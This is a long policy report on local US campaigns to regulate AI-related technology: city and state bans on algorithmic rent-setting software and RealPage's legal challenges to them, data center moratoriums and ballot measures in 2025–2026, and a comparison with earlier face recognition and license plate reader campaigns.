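In 2022 ProPublica published an investigation of RealPage, "Rent Going Up? One Company's Algorithm Could Be Why." Dozens of tenants sued, and courts consolidated more than 20 class actions in Tennessee. The attorneys general of the District of Columbia and Arizona filed their own cases. In August 2024 the Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, and in January 2025 the department sued six large landlords.

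San Francisco's ban on rent-setting software, the first, took effect in October 2024. Aaron Peskin, who had also written the city's face recognition ban, sponsored it. San Diego's sponsor was Sean Elo-Rivera, who later became a leading critic of the city's plate readers. Philadelphia's ban came from Nicolas O'Rourke of the Working Families Party, which unions and community groups founded. Antitrust advocates such as the Open Markets Institute defended the laws against RealPage. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies, called four of the cities a "strong example" for others in its campaign guide, *AI Regulation*.

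The lawsuits gave these sponsors a case they could present without doing their own research. In Berkeley, California, a city commission backed a ban 8–0. The proposal that went to the council, City of Berkeley's *Adopt an Ordinance to Prohibit the Sale or Use of Algorithmic Devices* (2025), summarized the government's antitrust complaint as background. The slides for council members cited ProPublica's story and called the practice "illegal price-fixing", although no court had ruled that it was. They also included a reassurance that landlords could still look up rents on websites such as Zillow.

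The laws differ in what they forbid. Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026), a law firm's guide for landlords, lists all fourteen, including these eight:

| Place and start date | What the law forbids | Who can sue, and for how much |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, October 2024 | Sale or use of software that advises on rents or occupancy using competitors' private data | Tenants, up to $1,000 per apartment per month |
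| Philadelphia, February 2025 | Software that gathers private data from landlords and recommends rents | The city, and tenants for triple their losses or $2,000 per violation |
| Providence, May 2025 | Use of rent-setting algorithms | The city, up to $500 a day |
| Jersey City, June 2025 | Landlords' use of services that coordinate rents | The city and private parties; fines up to $2,000 a day |
| Seattle, July 2025 | Specified "coordinating services" | Up to $7,500 per violation |
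| Spokane, January 2026 | Landlords' purchase of coordinating services | The city, up to $5,000 per violation |
| Berkeley, January 2026 | Sale or use of software that recommends rents using competitors' recent private data | The city and tenants, up to $1,000 per apartment per month |
| Minneapolis, March 2026 | Software that uses competitors' private data to advise on rents or vacancies | Tenants |

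A ban on selling rent-setting software targets one vendor instead of hundreds of landlords, while a ban on using it lets tenants sue a landlord they already know. Which data the law covers matters more, because a vendor can keep selling its software under a law limited to private data by switching to public information, such as advertised rents. Morgan Lewis reports that several vendors have already made this switch. It largely satisfies campaigners who object to collusion, but not those who object to algorithms setting rents at all, since the software can still raise a rent when a competitor advertises a higher one.

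### RealPage sues Berkeley

Berkeley's council gave its ban final approval on 25 March 2025. RealPage sued on 2 April, arguing that the ordinance violated the First Amendment by stopping it from giving landlords advice. According to Nagaram's Open Markets Institute article, *RealPage Claims Berkeley Ban on Algorithmic Rent-Setting Violated Its Free Speech*, this was the first time the company had used that argument.

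Berkeley wrote in its ordinance that the law regulated only software that shares private data, but it didn't exclude public information from its definition of competitor data. RealPage could therefore say, in an announcement carried by REI INK (*RealPage Sues City of Berkeley to Stop Unconstitutional Ordinance Banning Lawful Speech*), that the city was banning "math and publicly available information". San Francisco's narrower definition may help explain why RealPage sued Berkeley instead.

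The court never ruled on whether Berkeley's ban was constitutional. The city agreed not to enforce it while the court considered RealPage's request to block it. In *Amendments to Ordinance Prohibiting the Sale or Use of Coordinated Pricing Algorithms* (Brown, 2025), the city attorney told the council in June that the case was already costly and that RealPage would extend the court deadlines only if the city amended, repealed or suspended the ban. The council voted 9–0 to suspend it until March 2026. In November, after talks with the company, Brown proposed amendments that she expected to end the lawsuit. The council passed them 8–0, and RealPage dropped its case for good in January 2026.

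Comparing the City of Berkeley's suspended *Ordinance No. 7,974-N.S* (2025) with its final *Ordinance No. 7,992-N.S* (2025) shows what RealPage gained.

| | Before the talks | After the talks |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor data | Any information, named or anonymous | Only private information less than 90 days old |
| What vendors may not sell | Software that sets, recommends or advises on rents | Software that sets or recommends rents |
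| Exemptions | Anonymous trade association reports; tools for setting affordable housing limits | Also appraisals, research for project financing, and testing and training software |
| Findings | The software "artificially" inflates rents; RealPage named | The programs are "reported as having an impact" on rental markets; no company named |
| Penalties | Up to $1,000 per apartment per month | The same |

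RealPage didn't get everything it might have wanted, since the ban on sale and tenants' right to sue landlords survived. The 90-day limit also keeps landlords from using the software to learn whether others are currently discounting, which is what a cartel most needs to know. But the exemption for training is generous, because a developer can train a model on fresh private data from every landlord in the city, provided the software doesn't use such data when it makes a recommendation. The settlement that the Justice Department proposed later that month is stricter on this point and limits RealPage to training on private data at least a year old.

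Some of the deleted findings were weak. The council had cited a 19% rise in median East Bay rents over nine years as proof that the software had contributed to "double-digit rent increases", but that rise is about 2% a year, less than inflation.

### Did the lawsuit scare other cities?

Two weeks after RealPage sued Berkeley, Angelita Morillo, a city councillor in Portland, Oregon, withdrew her own proposed ban. Willamette Week's *Morillo Drops AI Software Ban Amidst Berkeley Lawsuit Over Similar Policy* (2025) linked her decision to the case. Nagaram concluded that the suit appeared to have discouraged other governments.

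The lawsuit didn't deter other cities for long. San Diego passed its ban that same month, and Portland later adopted one, which took effect in February 2026. When RealPage sued, four cities had passed bans: San Francisco, Philadelphia, Minneapolis and Berkeley. Nine of the other ten laws on Morgan Lewis's list have taken effect since then, and the tenth, in Rockville, Maryland, will do so in January 2027. The lawsuit probably did more to shape these laws than to stop them, because other cities could see which wording had got Berkeley sued.

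Congress posed a larger threat. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI laws. Its definition of AI was broad enough to cover software that makes recommendations, so it would probably have suspended every rent-setting ban in the country. The Senate removed the provision in July. AI Now's guide describes a later attempt to attach a similar limit to a defence bill, and a December 2025 executive order aimed at a national AI policy that would override state laws.

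### The federal settlement and the state laws

The federal settlement, which the Trump administration's Justice Department proposed in November 2025, lets RealPage keep selling its software but bars it from using competitors' current private data to recommend rents. The software also cannot favour rent increases by default, for example by making it easier to raise a price than to cut one, according to Fenwick's *DOJ's RealPage Settlement*. No court found that RealPage had broken the law.

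People on opposite sides agreed that the settlement's terms were mild. *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, from the law firm Taft, told landlords they could carry on "mostly with business as usual". An antitrust advocate quoted by Common Dreams called the settlement "BS". Yet its central term, the limit on current private data, is also the core of most city bans. Disappointed advocates mainly wanted a finding of guilt or a penalty, which the cities' laws could now provide.

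The same week, RealPage sued New York State. In October 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul had signed an amendment to the state's antitrust statute that made New York the first state to ban algorithmic rent-setting. In its brief, RealPage called the law the "Rent Advice Statute" and argued that the company provides advice, which the First Amendment protects.

RealPage had more success this time. On 29 September 2026 Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked the part of New York's law that barred landlords from setting rents using recommendations from software with a "coordinating function". She held that the recommendations are commercial speech, even though software generates them (Devlin, 2026, *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*). A government may restrict commercial speech if the restriction reasonably fits its purpose, and she thought New York would probably fail to show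 that, though she called it a "close call". The state has asked her to reconsider, and the rest of the law remains in force.

RealPage's critics are right that there is no free speech defence for an agreement to fix prices, which is illegal however the parties phrase it. But the city and state bans help tenants because they punish the use of a software recommendation without requiring proof of an agreement. This makes cases easier to win, but it also strengthens the free speech argument against the bans. The blocked part of New York's law applied to landlords, so a city can't avoid a free speech challenge just by leaving software vendors out of its ordinance.

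California's more cautious law, AB 325, took effect in January 2026 and covers pricing algorithms in every industry. It forbids companies to use or distribute a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade, or to coerce others into adopting the prices it recommends. It also makes lawsuits over these practices easier to start. Because AB 325 applies only where there is an agreement or coercion, it should be less exposed to RealPage's argument, but tenants who sue under it must prove more than they would under San Francisco's ordinance.

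### What tenants had that surveillance campaigners lacked

Price-fixing was already illegal, so campaigners didn't have to persuade anyone that it was wrong, and they had allies with the power to demand documents. In October 2026 a federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). RealPage also failed to get the nine states' case against it dismissed, in the same week as the New York ruling. Campaigners against surveillance, by contrast, mostly had to find their own evidence through records requests, and few of the people police searched could expect any money.

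The antitrust cases also made the local bans enforceable. Portland's ban on face recognition in shops had not led to many lawsuits, but by August 2026 tenants had sued landlords under the rent-setting laws of San Francisco, San Diego, Seattle and Philadelphia, and the city of Providence had sued a landlord. These suits use evidence from the antitrust litigation, including landlords' public admissions that they used the software. Lawyers have reason to take such cases because a landlord who broke San Francisco's law for a year in a 100-unit building could owe $1.2 million, at $1,000 per apartment per month.

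The opposition was different too. Defenders of the software argued that cities should build more homes, and no police chief warned these councils that a ban would leave a murderer free. Will Swaim, president of the California Policy Center, made the housing argument about Berkeley, and Mason (2026), in *Algorithmic Rental Pricing is an Affordable Housing Solution*, blamed high rents on a shortage of homes rather than on software. Mason may be right about the main cause, but a shortage doesn't justify price-fixing, and it makes price-fixing easier because tenants have fewer places to go. A better objection, made by Terziev and Gulker (2026) in *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws*, is that the laws are fragmented and vague. Morgan Lewis supports the first point, warning landlords that a product can comply with the federal settlement and still break a city's ordinance.

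A private company can also fight a ban in ways that a police department can't. Vendors have no constitutional right to a city's business, so councils could refuse to buy face recognition or plate readers without much fear of a free speech case. When a city forbids a company to sell to others, it has to defend the ban in court against a company that may be able to spend far more. Berkeley's council changed its law even though it never lost its majority for the ban.

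In November 2026, the Los Angeles City Council unanimously asked housing staff for recommendations on regulating rent-setting algorithms and other AI that housing providers use (*LA City Looks to Regulate Rent-Setting Technology*, 2026). The motion, by Councilwoman Eunisses Hernandez, calls for registration, transparency requirements and safeguards. These rules could go beyond price-fixing to cover software that pools no data and fixes no prices. For such software, the city couldn't rely on antitrust law or on evidence from the RealPage cases.

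## Data centers, 2025–2026: zoning, moratoriums and ballot measures

No city can regulate how a company trains an AI model, but a city can refuse to host the data centers where the training happens. Data centers need land, building permits, a great deal of electricity and often water for cooling, and local governments have a say over most of these. A city that refuses them is probably also on firmer legal ground than Berkeley was when it restricted rent-setting software, because limiting what can be built on a site doesn't stop anyone from giving advice.

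The AI Now Institute's guide for campaigners, *Bans and Moratoriums*, cites restrictions in Atlanta and in Groton, Connecticut. Atlanta banned data centers in the zoning district along its Beltline, a loop of trails and parks. Groton paused data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and later banned those larger than 12,500.

These powers are imprecise, since one data center may train a frontier model while another stores hospital records. Local laws therefore tend to use size, measured in floor area or electrical capacity, as a stand-in for purpose. They mainly target "hyperscale" centers, the very large ones that companies such as Amazon and Microsoft use for cloud computing and AI. Co-location centers, which rent space to many customers, are often smaller.

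### Seattle's two-month campaign

On 10 April 2026, Seattle residents learned from the news that four companies had approached the city's electric utility about building five large data centers. Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework* put their combined peak demand at 369 megawatts, enough for about 300,000 homes and equal to a third of the city's average use. *Seattle Advances Data Center Moratorium, Amid Public Backlash* (Sundberg, 2026) pointed out that the city could respond through electricity rates as well as zoning because it owns the utility, Seattle City Light.

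Ten days later, supporters of a moratorium had sent the council more than 37,000 letters in about 30 hours, according to KIRO 7's *Pushback swiftly grows against data center proposal in Seattle* (2026). By June the total had passed 98,000. Common Dreams attributes these to 98,000 residents, but GeekWire's count of emails is safer, because one person can send several and people outside Seattle can send them too. Two of the four companies dropped their plans while the letters were still arriving.

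The campaign moved quickly because its organizers had already worked together on AI. The previous autumn and winter, the Seattle branch of the Democratic Socialists of America, the climate group 350 Seattle and the activist group Troublemakers had held public forums on the subject. The forums led to a network, Washington AI Resistance, which lobbied for AI and data center bills in the 2026 state legislature. Most of the bills failed. The main data center bill, HB 2515, would have made data centers cover their own grid costs and publish sustainability reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It failed in the state Senate after heavy lobbying by Amazon, Microsoft and other technology companies. But the network kept its partnerships and mailing lists, which Lauren Redfield of the Democratic Socialists told Common Dreams "existed before we needed them to".

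More than 50 organizations, including the teachers' union and a hospitality workers' union, signed a letter endorsing the moratorium. San Francisco's coalition against face recognition, by contrast, had listed no unions. Members of Amazon Employees for Climate Justice also testified, asking the council to add renewable energy requirements and labor protections. Some Amazon workers who spoke for the moratorium later accused their bosses of retaliating, according to The Burner, the local news site that published *Seattle's Historic Moratorium Didn't Stop This Data Center* (Krieg, 2026).

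Much of this history comes from a Common Dreams article by a member of three of the groups involved, but the official record also shows little resistance to the bill. It was introduced on 19 May, cleared committee 5–0 on 3 June and passed 9–0 on 9 June (Seattle City Clerk, 2026). Mayor Katie Wilson, who had suggested a moratorium in April, signed it two days later. More than 50 people testified at the final meeting, and none spoke in favor of data centers.

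Amazon and Microsoft had fought the state bill but had less at stake in the city, because neither operates a data center there. Amazon's cluster is in Oregon, and Microsoft's data centers in Washington are in Quincy, a farming town in the center of the state. The closest thing to organized opposition came from the Seattle Metropolitan Chamber of Commerce, whose chief executive, Joe Nguyen, had sponsored Washington's face recognition law as a state senator. He told Axios (2026) that the city's policies risked being "more symbolic than they are functional", because the projects could move elsewhere.

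### What Seattle's moratorium doesn't stop

Seattle's *An ordinance relating to land use and zoning* (2026) bars the city from accepting or processing applications for data centers with a capacity above 20 megavolt-amperes, roughly the load of 16,000 homes. It lasts 365 days, and the council can renew it for six months at a time.

The ordinance lets each of the roughly 30 smaller data centers already operating in the city expand by up to 20 megavolt-amperes. If all of them expanded by the full amount, they would add about 600 megavolt-amperes, far more than the five proposals that caused the outcry. That much growth is unlikely because the centers are all downtown and many probably lack the space, but the exemption has no overall cap.

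It also does not cover applications filed before the vote. Eleven days before the council acted, Digital Realty, a co-location company, filed for a six-story data center downtown. That project is going ahead, as is a nine-story one in the industrial district south of downtown. The two would add nearly 100 megawatts at peak, according to Krieg, or more than a quarter of the demand that alarmed residents in April. 350 Seattle responded by asking the permitting department to require more environmental review.

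To act fast, the council had declared an emergency, skipped the usual environmental review of its own ordinance and postponed the public hearing until after the vote. But two months of public debate still gave developers time to file. A council that passed such a measure within days of the first report would cover more projects but have less time to hear from the people affected.

GeekWire reported that council member Debora Juarez drew applause at the final meeting when she said she would stop AI and data centers altogether if she had the power. But in the council's announcement, she said the moratorium "does not stop AI or data centers".

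### Conservative counties and small towns

Most of the places that have restricted data centers are unlike Seattle, a liberal city with experienced activists. In Lysander, a town near Syracuse, New York, more than 350 residents came to a town board meeting in May 2026 to oppose a proposed 300-megawatt center on 120 acres. The board unanimously passed a six-month moratorium that night, according to Rockefeller Institute (2026). The council in Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 in November to extend its pause until the end of June 2027.

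Hood County, Texas, shows how limited legal powers can keep a county from acting on residents' objections. Its commissioners voted in 2026 to remove the county's license plate readers, which they could do because the county was the customer. They also considered a pause on data center applications, but twice declined after people questioned whether they had the authority, according to Perkins Coie's *The Rack Report* (2026). Texas gives its cities zoning powers that it mostly withholds from counties, so rural residents, who live where the largest data centers tend to be built, have the weakest legal means of restricting them. The state later imposed its own pause through its environmental agency.

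The Memphis campaign was older than Seattle's but came closer to defeat. Black-led groups, including Memphis Community Against Pollution, had fought the pollution from a data center built by Elon Musk's xAI and the project's lack of public oversight. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney 2026) traces much of the current national opposition to that campaign. Yet in October 2026 an 18-month moratorium failed in the Memphis council on a 6–6 tie, and a 135-day version passed 7–5.

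### From Port Washington to Ohio

In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, a Milwaukee suburb, passed a measure that requires voter approval before the city creates a large tax incremental district, in which a city pays for a project's roads and pipes out of the extra property tax the project is expected to bring. The measure passed 2,710 to 1,371, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026). It does not mention data centers, but Katzenberger (2026), in *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*, called it the first of its kind. It came too late for the campus that prompted it, a Vantage Data Centers project backed by President Trump, but it made later projects harder to subsidize.

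In Janesville, also in Wisconsin, opponents of an $8 billion, 800-megawatt campus on a former General Motors site proposed a similar measure, which would require voters' approval for any development on the site costing more than $450 million. It passed in November. Both measures shifted the argument from technology to who decides, so a resident with no opinion on AI could easily vote for them.

Ohio volunteers led by residents of rural Brown and Adams counties first drafted a state constitutional amendment to ban data centers that need more than about 25 megawatts. The Ohio Ballot Board let it proceed as a single question in April, but the group had about three months to gather more than 413,000 valid signatures from half of the state's 88 counties, according to WYSU's *A proposed big data center ban in Ohio clears hurdle* (2026). The amendment apparently did not reach the November ballot.

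There were 21 local measures. The Ohio cities of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers using more than 25 megawatts. The statewide proposal had the same threshold, which suggests that local campaigners reused its text. Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned data centers outright (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The failed statewide campaign thus left wording, and probably volunteers, that towns could use.

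### Forty of forty-one

Supporters of data center restrictions won 40 of the 41 local measures on ballots across the country on 3 November. They had also won all six measures decided earlier in the year, bringing Ballotpedia's total to 46 of 47, as reported in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026).

Not all of the 40 wins were bans. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a results tracker, sorts every question into "restrict" or "allow", so it counts a No vote on whether a council should welcome data centers as "restrict". Several of the Illinois and New Jersey questions were only advisory. Nevada voters kept an existing restriction by refusing to open one valley to data centers. The single loss was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review for industrial projects in general.

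Mahoney reports that 77% of voters in these contests rejected data center development. These voters are not a representative sample of Americans, because more than half of the measures began as citizens' petitions, which people organize where a project has already made them angry. Still, support for restrictions went well beyond those towns. A Bowling Green State University poll the month before found that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers, and Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat there after calling his opponent "the face of data centers".

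This count includes measures that lost, unlike a list of bans, but it leaves out petitions that never reached a ballot. Ohio's amendment seems to have been one of these.

### How many restrictions, and how much they delay

Estimates of the number of local restrictions differ even more than the counts of cancelled plate reader contracts. Deseret News (2026) cited a tracker of moratoriums in force, while *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) reported a running total since 2023. A month later, Tech Brew's *Data center states are banning data centers* gave a much higher figure. More conservative estimates came from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank whose report the law firm Duane Morris summarized, and the National League of Cities, whose tracker Route Fifty covered in *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). The highest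 number comes from GatherGov, a company that searches local government meeting records, and appears in *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026).

| Reported by | Date in 2026 | What the count covers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deseret News | April | Places with a moratorium in force (plus four with permanent bans) | 69 |
| Chang | Late June | Temporary and permanent restrictions since 2023, most of them from 2026 | More than 300 |
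| Tech Brew | July | Towns and counties that have blocked or restricted new data centers | More than 500 |
| Duane Morris, from the Bipartisan Policy Center | 29 July | Local moratoriums | 54 |
| Route Fifty, from the National League of Cities | August | Local governments that at least attempted a moratorium or ban | 76 |
| Adhikari | 10 September | Jurisdictions that have paused construction, according to meeting records | 632 |

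Differences in definition cannot fully explain why one organization found 54 moratoriums in the same month that another source reported more than 500 restrictions. The low counts are probably incomplete, since small towns rarely make national news, and Route Fifty itself noted that the true figure was likely higher. The high counts may mix full moratoriums with lesser restrictions, and some of the jump from 300 to 500 may reflect better searching. The rise is hard to doubt, though, because most of the trackers put most of the activity in 2026. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction.

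States moved more slowly. At least 15 considered a moratorium. Maine's legislature passed one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. In the summer, New York Governor Kathy Hochul launched the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale centers. Aton found other governors and legislators reluctant to follow her.

These restrictions have so far delayed very little construction. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and data center industries, checked each project in areas with moratoriums. The projects totalled about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity, and the firm expected the moratoriums to delay only three of them, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. SemiAnalysis projected that 38 gigawatts would open nationwide in 2027. In most cases, the moratorium did not cover the site, began after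 the project had its permit, or expired before the developer needed approval.

That audit is the best measure of their direct effect, and Seattle's experience fits it, but it understates the total effect. It leaves out the pause in Texas, and an audit of existing plans is unlikely to capture projects that companies never proposed or gave up early, like the two withdrawn in Seattle. Some governments now restrict data centers before any developer arrives, which Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, called a new phase. Boise, Idaho, had no applications for what its mayor, Lauren McLean, calls "mega data centers" when its council approved a moratorium on 10 November. A pause adopted before anyone applies takes effect before a permit can be issued, but its effect won't appear in any list of delayed projects.

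Developers can also move their projects. After xAI met resistance in Memphis, it put a new data center across the state line in Mississippi, though the AI Now Institute observes that people on both sides breathe the same air. Moratoriums spread to most states within months, probably because many residents now see a data center as a burden, even though competition for tax revenue would be expected to discourage towns from adopting them. When one town adopts a moratorium, the next town becomes the obvious place to build, which gives it a reason to adopt one too. Burien and Renton, both near Seattle, were already considering moratoriums when Seattle voted.

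### Electricity bills, or AI?

The official reasons for these laws are almost entirely about local effects. Seattle's ordinance lists strain on the grid and the water supply, higher utility costs, noise, heat and emissions. It mentions artificial intelligence once, as a reason the city's economy may need more data centers. Memphis and Marshalltown, Iowa, gave similar lists. Zoning law encourages this focus because a city has to justify a limit on land use by the building's effects on its surroundings. Fear of what a model might do elsewhere would be a weak defense in court.

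Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that utility costs and data centers came up almost every time. He also objected that companies build disproportionately in Black communities.

People who testified in Seattle also raised job losses, government surveillance and mistrust of technology companies. Ben Jones of 350 Seattle told Common Dreams that the public regards data centers as "the bridge to AI" and dislikes AI itself. For these opponents, the permit hearing is one of the few places where anyone in government will accept their objections. But Jones speaks for an organization that opposes the buildout, and nobody has measured how many of the 98,000 emails came from people who share his view. Seattle campaigners cite a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters thought it urgent that the government enact regulations, but someone who only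 wants cheaper electricity and doesn't object to AI could agree with that.

The mixture of concerns helps win votes because it brings together people worried about noise, jobs and climate change. It is also a weakness, because a developer that pays for its own power lines, recycles its water and muffles its fans would address nearly every finding in Seattle's ordinance. Opponents who care about AI itself would then lose most of their allies. Few of the measures would affect a data center in another state, whatever a national halt might do about the risks of frontier AI.

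### Jobs, taxes and the case against a pause

The data center industry mainly offers towns money, and in some places it has kept its promises. The Seattle Times' *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026), an opinion essay against the pause, uses Quincy as its example. The ten largest taxpayers in the surrounding county, seven of them data centers, paid $54 million in 2025, nearly 14 times what they paid before the first centers arrived. Quincy built a high school, a hospital and a fire station, while its property tax rates fell by about 70% in a decade. The essay also cites a Brookings Institution study of 93 counties that got their first large data center between 2008 and 2024, which found that private employment there rose by 4% to 5% over five to six years.

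This argument is good for a farming town but weaker for Seattle, where $54 million would be a tiny share of the budget and about 30 data centers already operate. States also give much of the money back. Front and Centered, an environmental justice group, found that data centers in Washington reported almost $200 million in tax breaks in 2025.

The essay's more serious objection is that a moratorium solves none of the problems it names. Cities could instead charge data centers the full cost of their power, set water standards and limit noise, and they could study the effects without halting applications. The best reply, illustrated by Seattle's two surviving projects, is that developers who file while a city is still studying may escape whatever rules the study recommends. The ordinance's rationale is therefore that fees and standards should exist before anyone applies. Washington's legislature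 also had a chance to adopt targeted rules in March, but the companies they would have covered lobbied against the bill.

Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that a moratorium works only if officials use it to gather data, make information public and bring legislators, companies and residents together. Seattle's plan meets that test. Its ordinance set deadlines of July 2026 for an electricity proposal and October for a water proposal, with a council vote on permanent zoning rules expected by March 2027, three months before the moratorium expires. The AI Now Institute recommends moratoriums of at least 180 days, but Memphis allowed 135 and Marshalltown four months. When Marshalltown's council took up its new zoning rules in November, it debated for more than three hours and sent part of the package back to the planning commission.

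A short moratorium can also turn into a long one. Edmond extended its moratorium because it wanted more time, and a council under pressure from residents may find it easier to extend again than to write rules that would allow construction. Campaigners who want a ban would have no reason to object, but a council that promised only to study the issue would find repeated extensions hard to defend.

Aton notes that companies, like the tobacco industry before them, have to lobby hundreds of local governments at once. Overriding those governments would be simpler, so the AI Now Institute urges that any federal law on data centers leave states and cities free to set stricter rules. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium that would last until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation.

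In Washington State, local pressure has changed what the governor will support, though less than campaigners wanted. On 30 November Governor Bob Ferguson promised the most comprehensive data center regulations in the country and an end to what he called essentially the last tax break, worth $25 million a year. Sundberg (2026), in *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*, reports that the proposals resemble the bill that failed in March. They would also bar developers from requiring public agencies to sign nondisclosure agreements. A coalition of environmental and economic justice groups wants a three-year halt to all new data center construction instead, which Ferguson has not agreed to.

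## What the campaigns share and where they differ

The ten campaigns in this table cover all four technologies. Eight won the restriction they wanted, at least for a time. The Detroit campaign lost, and the Memphis campaign won a much shorter pause than it had asked for.

| Place | Legal power | Core coalition | Main message | Trigger | Main opponent | Outcome | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
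| San Francisco, 2019 | Ordinance on city agencies | ACLU, Bay Area privacy groups | Government could track anyone | No recent local incident | Police | Ban, 8–1 | Ban stands, oversight weaker |
| Portland, Oregon, 2020 | Ordinances on bureaus and businesses | A councillor, city staff, civil rights groups | Biased, and too hard for a city to check | San Francisco's vote | Trade associations, Amazon | Two bans, unanimous | Private ban still in city code |
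| Detroit, 2020 | Vote on a contract | Civil rights and community technology groups | Biased software in a Black city | Robert Williams's wrongful arrest | Police | Contract extended | Software in use under settlement rules |
| New Orleans, 2020 | Ordinance on city agencies | Eye on Surveillance | Police used it without rules | Proof of secret searches | Police | Ban, 6–1 | Cut back in 2022 |
| Minneapolis, 2021 | Ordinance on city agencies | Safety Not Surveillance | Mass surveillance, then racial bias | George Floyd's murder | Police | Ban, 13–0 | Ban stands |
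| Berkeley, 2025 | Ordinance on private firms | City commission, antitrust advocates | Price-fixing by software | Federal antitrust case | RealPage | Ban, then a rewrite | Narrower ban in force |
| Seattle, 2026 | Emergency zoning law | Socialists, climate groups, unions | Strain on power, water and bills | Five proposed data centers | Chamber of commerce | One-year pause, 9–0 | In force until June 2027 |
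| Lago Vista, Texas, 2026 | Contract | Residents | Government overreach | No known local incident | Flock | Cancelled, unanimous | Contract over |
| Memphis, 2026 | Moratorium | Black-led environmental groups | Pollution and no public say | xAI's data center | Half the council | 18 months failed, 135 days passed | Pause in force |
| San Diego, 2026 | Yearly vote under an oversight law | Immigrant, Muslim and civil rights groups | Outsiders can search the records | Fear of ICE, internal affairs searches | Police | Plate readers ended, unanimous | Cameras due down by February 2027 |

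### Do broad coalitions win?

Broad coalitions won in San Francisco and Seattle, but elsewhere a coalition's breadth did little to predict whether it would win. San Diego's campaigners had the support of 63 organizations when they lost in 2025, and they won a year later mainly because events had changed several council members' minds.

Many campaigns won with hardly any coalition. Commissioners in Davidson County, North Carolina, ended their license plate reader contract after 14 people spoke against it, according to the Institute for Justice's *New Database Tracking Cancelations of License Plate Reader Contracts* (2026). The council in Wylie, Texas, acted after 700 residents signed a petition. These places had less to give up than Detroit did.

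Tawana Petty, who organized against Detroit's contract, came to think that whether a ban passes depends more on the city than on the campaign. In The Leadership Conference's *Racial Disparities in Facial Recognition Technology Use in Policing*, she said bans were unlikely in most predominantly Black cities, especially those struggling with crime. Jackson, Mississippi, is a counterexample, and New Orleans was one for 19 months. But if she is broadly right, adding more groups to a coalition in such a city won't do much unless residents also feel safer.

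### Does a local victim matter more than an abstract risk?

Detroit's campaigners lost their vote despite Williams's arrest, while Somerville and Portland banned face recognition without a known local case, so a local victim is neither sufficient nor necessary. Few councils have a documented local victim anyway. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. Christopher Gatlin, one of those arrested, spent 17 months in jail for an assault he had not committed.

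Plate readers allow a larger test because the Institute for Justice gives a short reason for each cancellation. Of roughly 200 entries dated May to October 2026, fewer than ten mention a specific local error or misuse. Cumberland, Rhode Island, cancelled after a lawsuit over a false arrest, and Chesterton, Indiana, cancelled after appointing a special prosecutor to investigate a former police corporal. Most entries cite residents' concerns, privacy or public trust. The one-line summaries may omit some local incidents, but misuse with specific victims in other towns, such as the women whom officers had stalked, was enough to persuade many officials to cancel.

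Opponents of data centers could point to a building site and its electricity demand, so they didn't need a victim. *The Infrastructure Divide*, a 2026 study that sorted about 240 Reddit posts against data centers into themes, found one post that compared an 800-megawatt campus to adding a "new city". The study placed only 31 posts, or 13%, under political opposition, a theme that included Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a national pause. Reddit users aren't typical voters, but the reasons given in Seattle's ordinance have much the same emphasis.

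### Images of an authoritarian future

Face recognition campaigns relied more on fear of what governments might do later. Schopmans and Tuncer Ebetürk (2024), in *Techno-authoritarian imaginaries and the politics of resistance against facial recognition technology*, compared campaigns in the United States and the European Union. They argue that this kind of resistance is unusual because people act before the harm arrives and oppose existing authorities rather than a new anti-democratic movement. Activists make sense of an unfamiliar technology through "techno-authoritarian imaginaries", shared pictures of a future in which governments and companies use technology to take away people's democratic rights. Aaron Peskin drew on such a picture when he told San Francisco's supervisors, "We can have good policing without being a police state."

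The two researchers also argue that these pictures depend on a region's history, and that the differences affect how officials and companies respond. Machado's 2025 *Imaginários tecno-autoritários na América Latina* summarizes their findings. American groups such as the ACLU stressed both mass surveillance and racial bias, and companies and police responded to the concern about bias by offering technical fixes. European groups stressed that indiscriminate surveillance violates fundamental rights, and their argument contributed to a proposed ban on remote biometric identification, which later drafts of the EU's AI Act weakened.

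This supports the view that campaigns built on accuracy are easier to defuse. But comparing two regions can't isolate the effect of the message, because European campaigners could also appeal to the EU's data protection law and its Charter of Fundamental Rights, while Americans had no comparable federal law.

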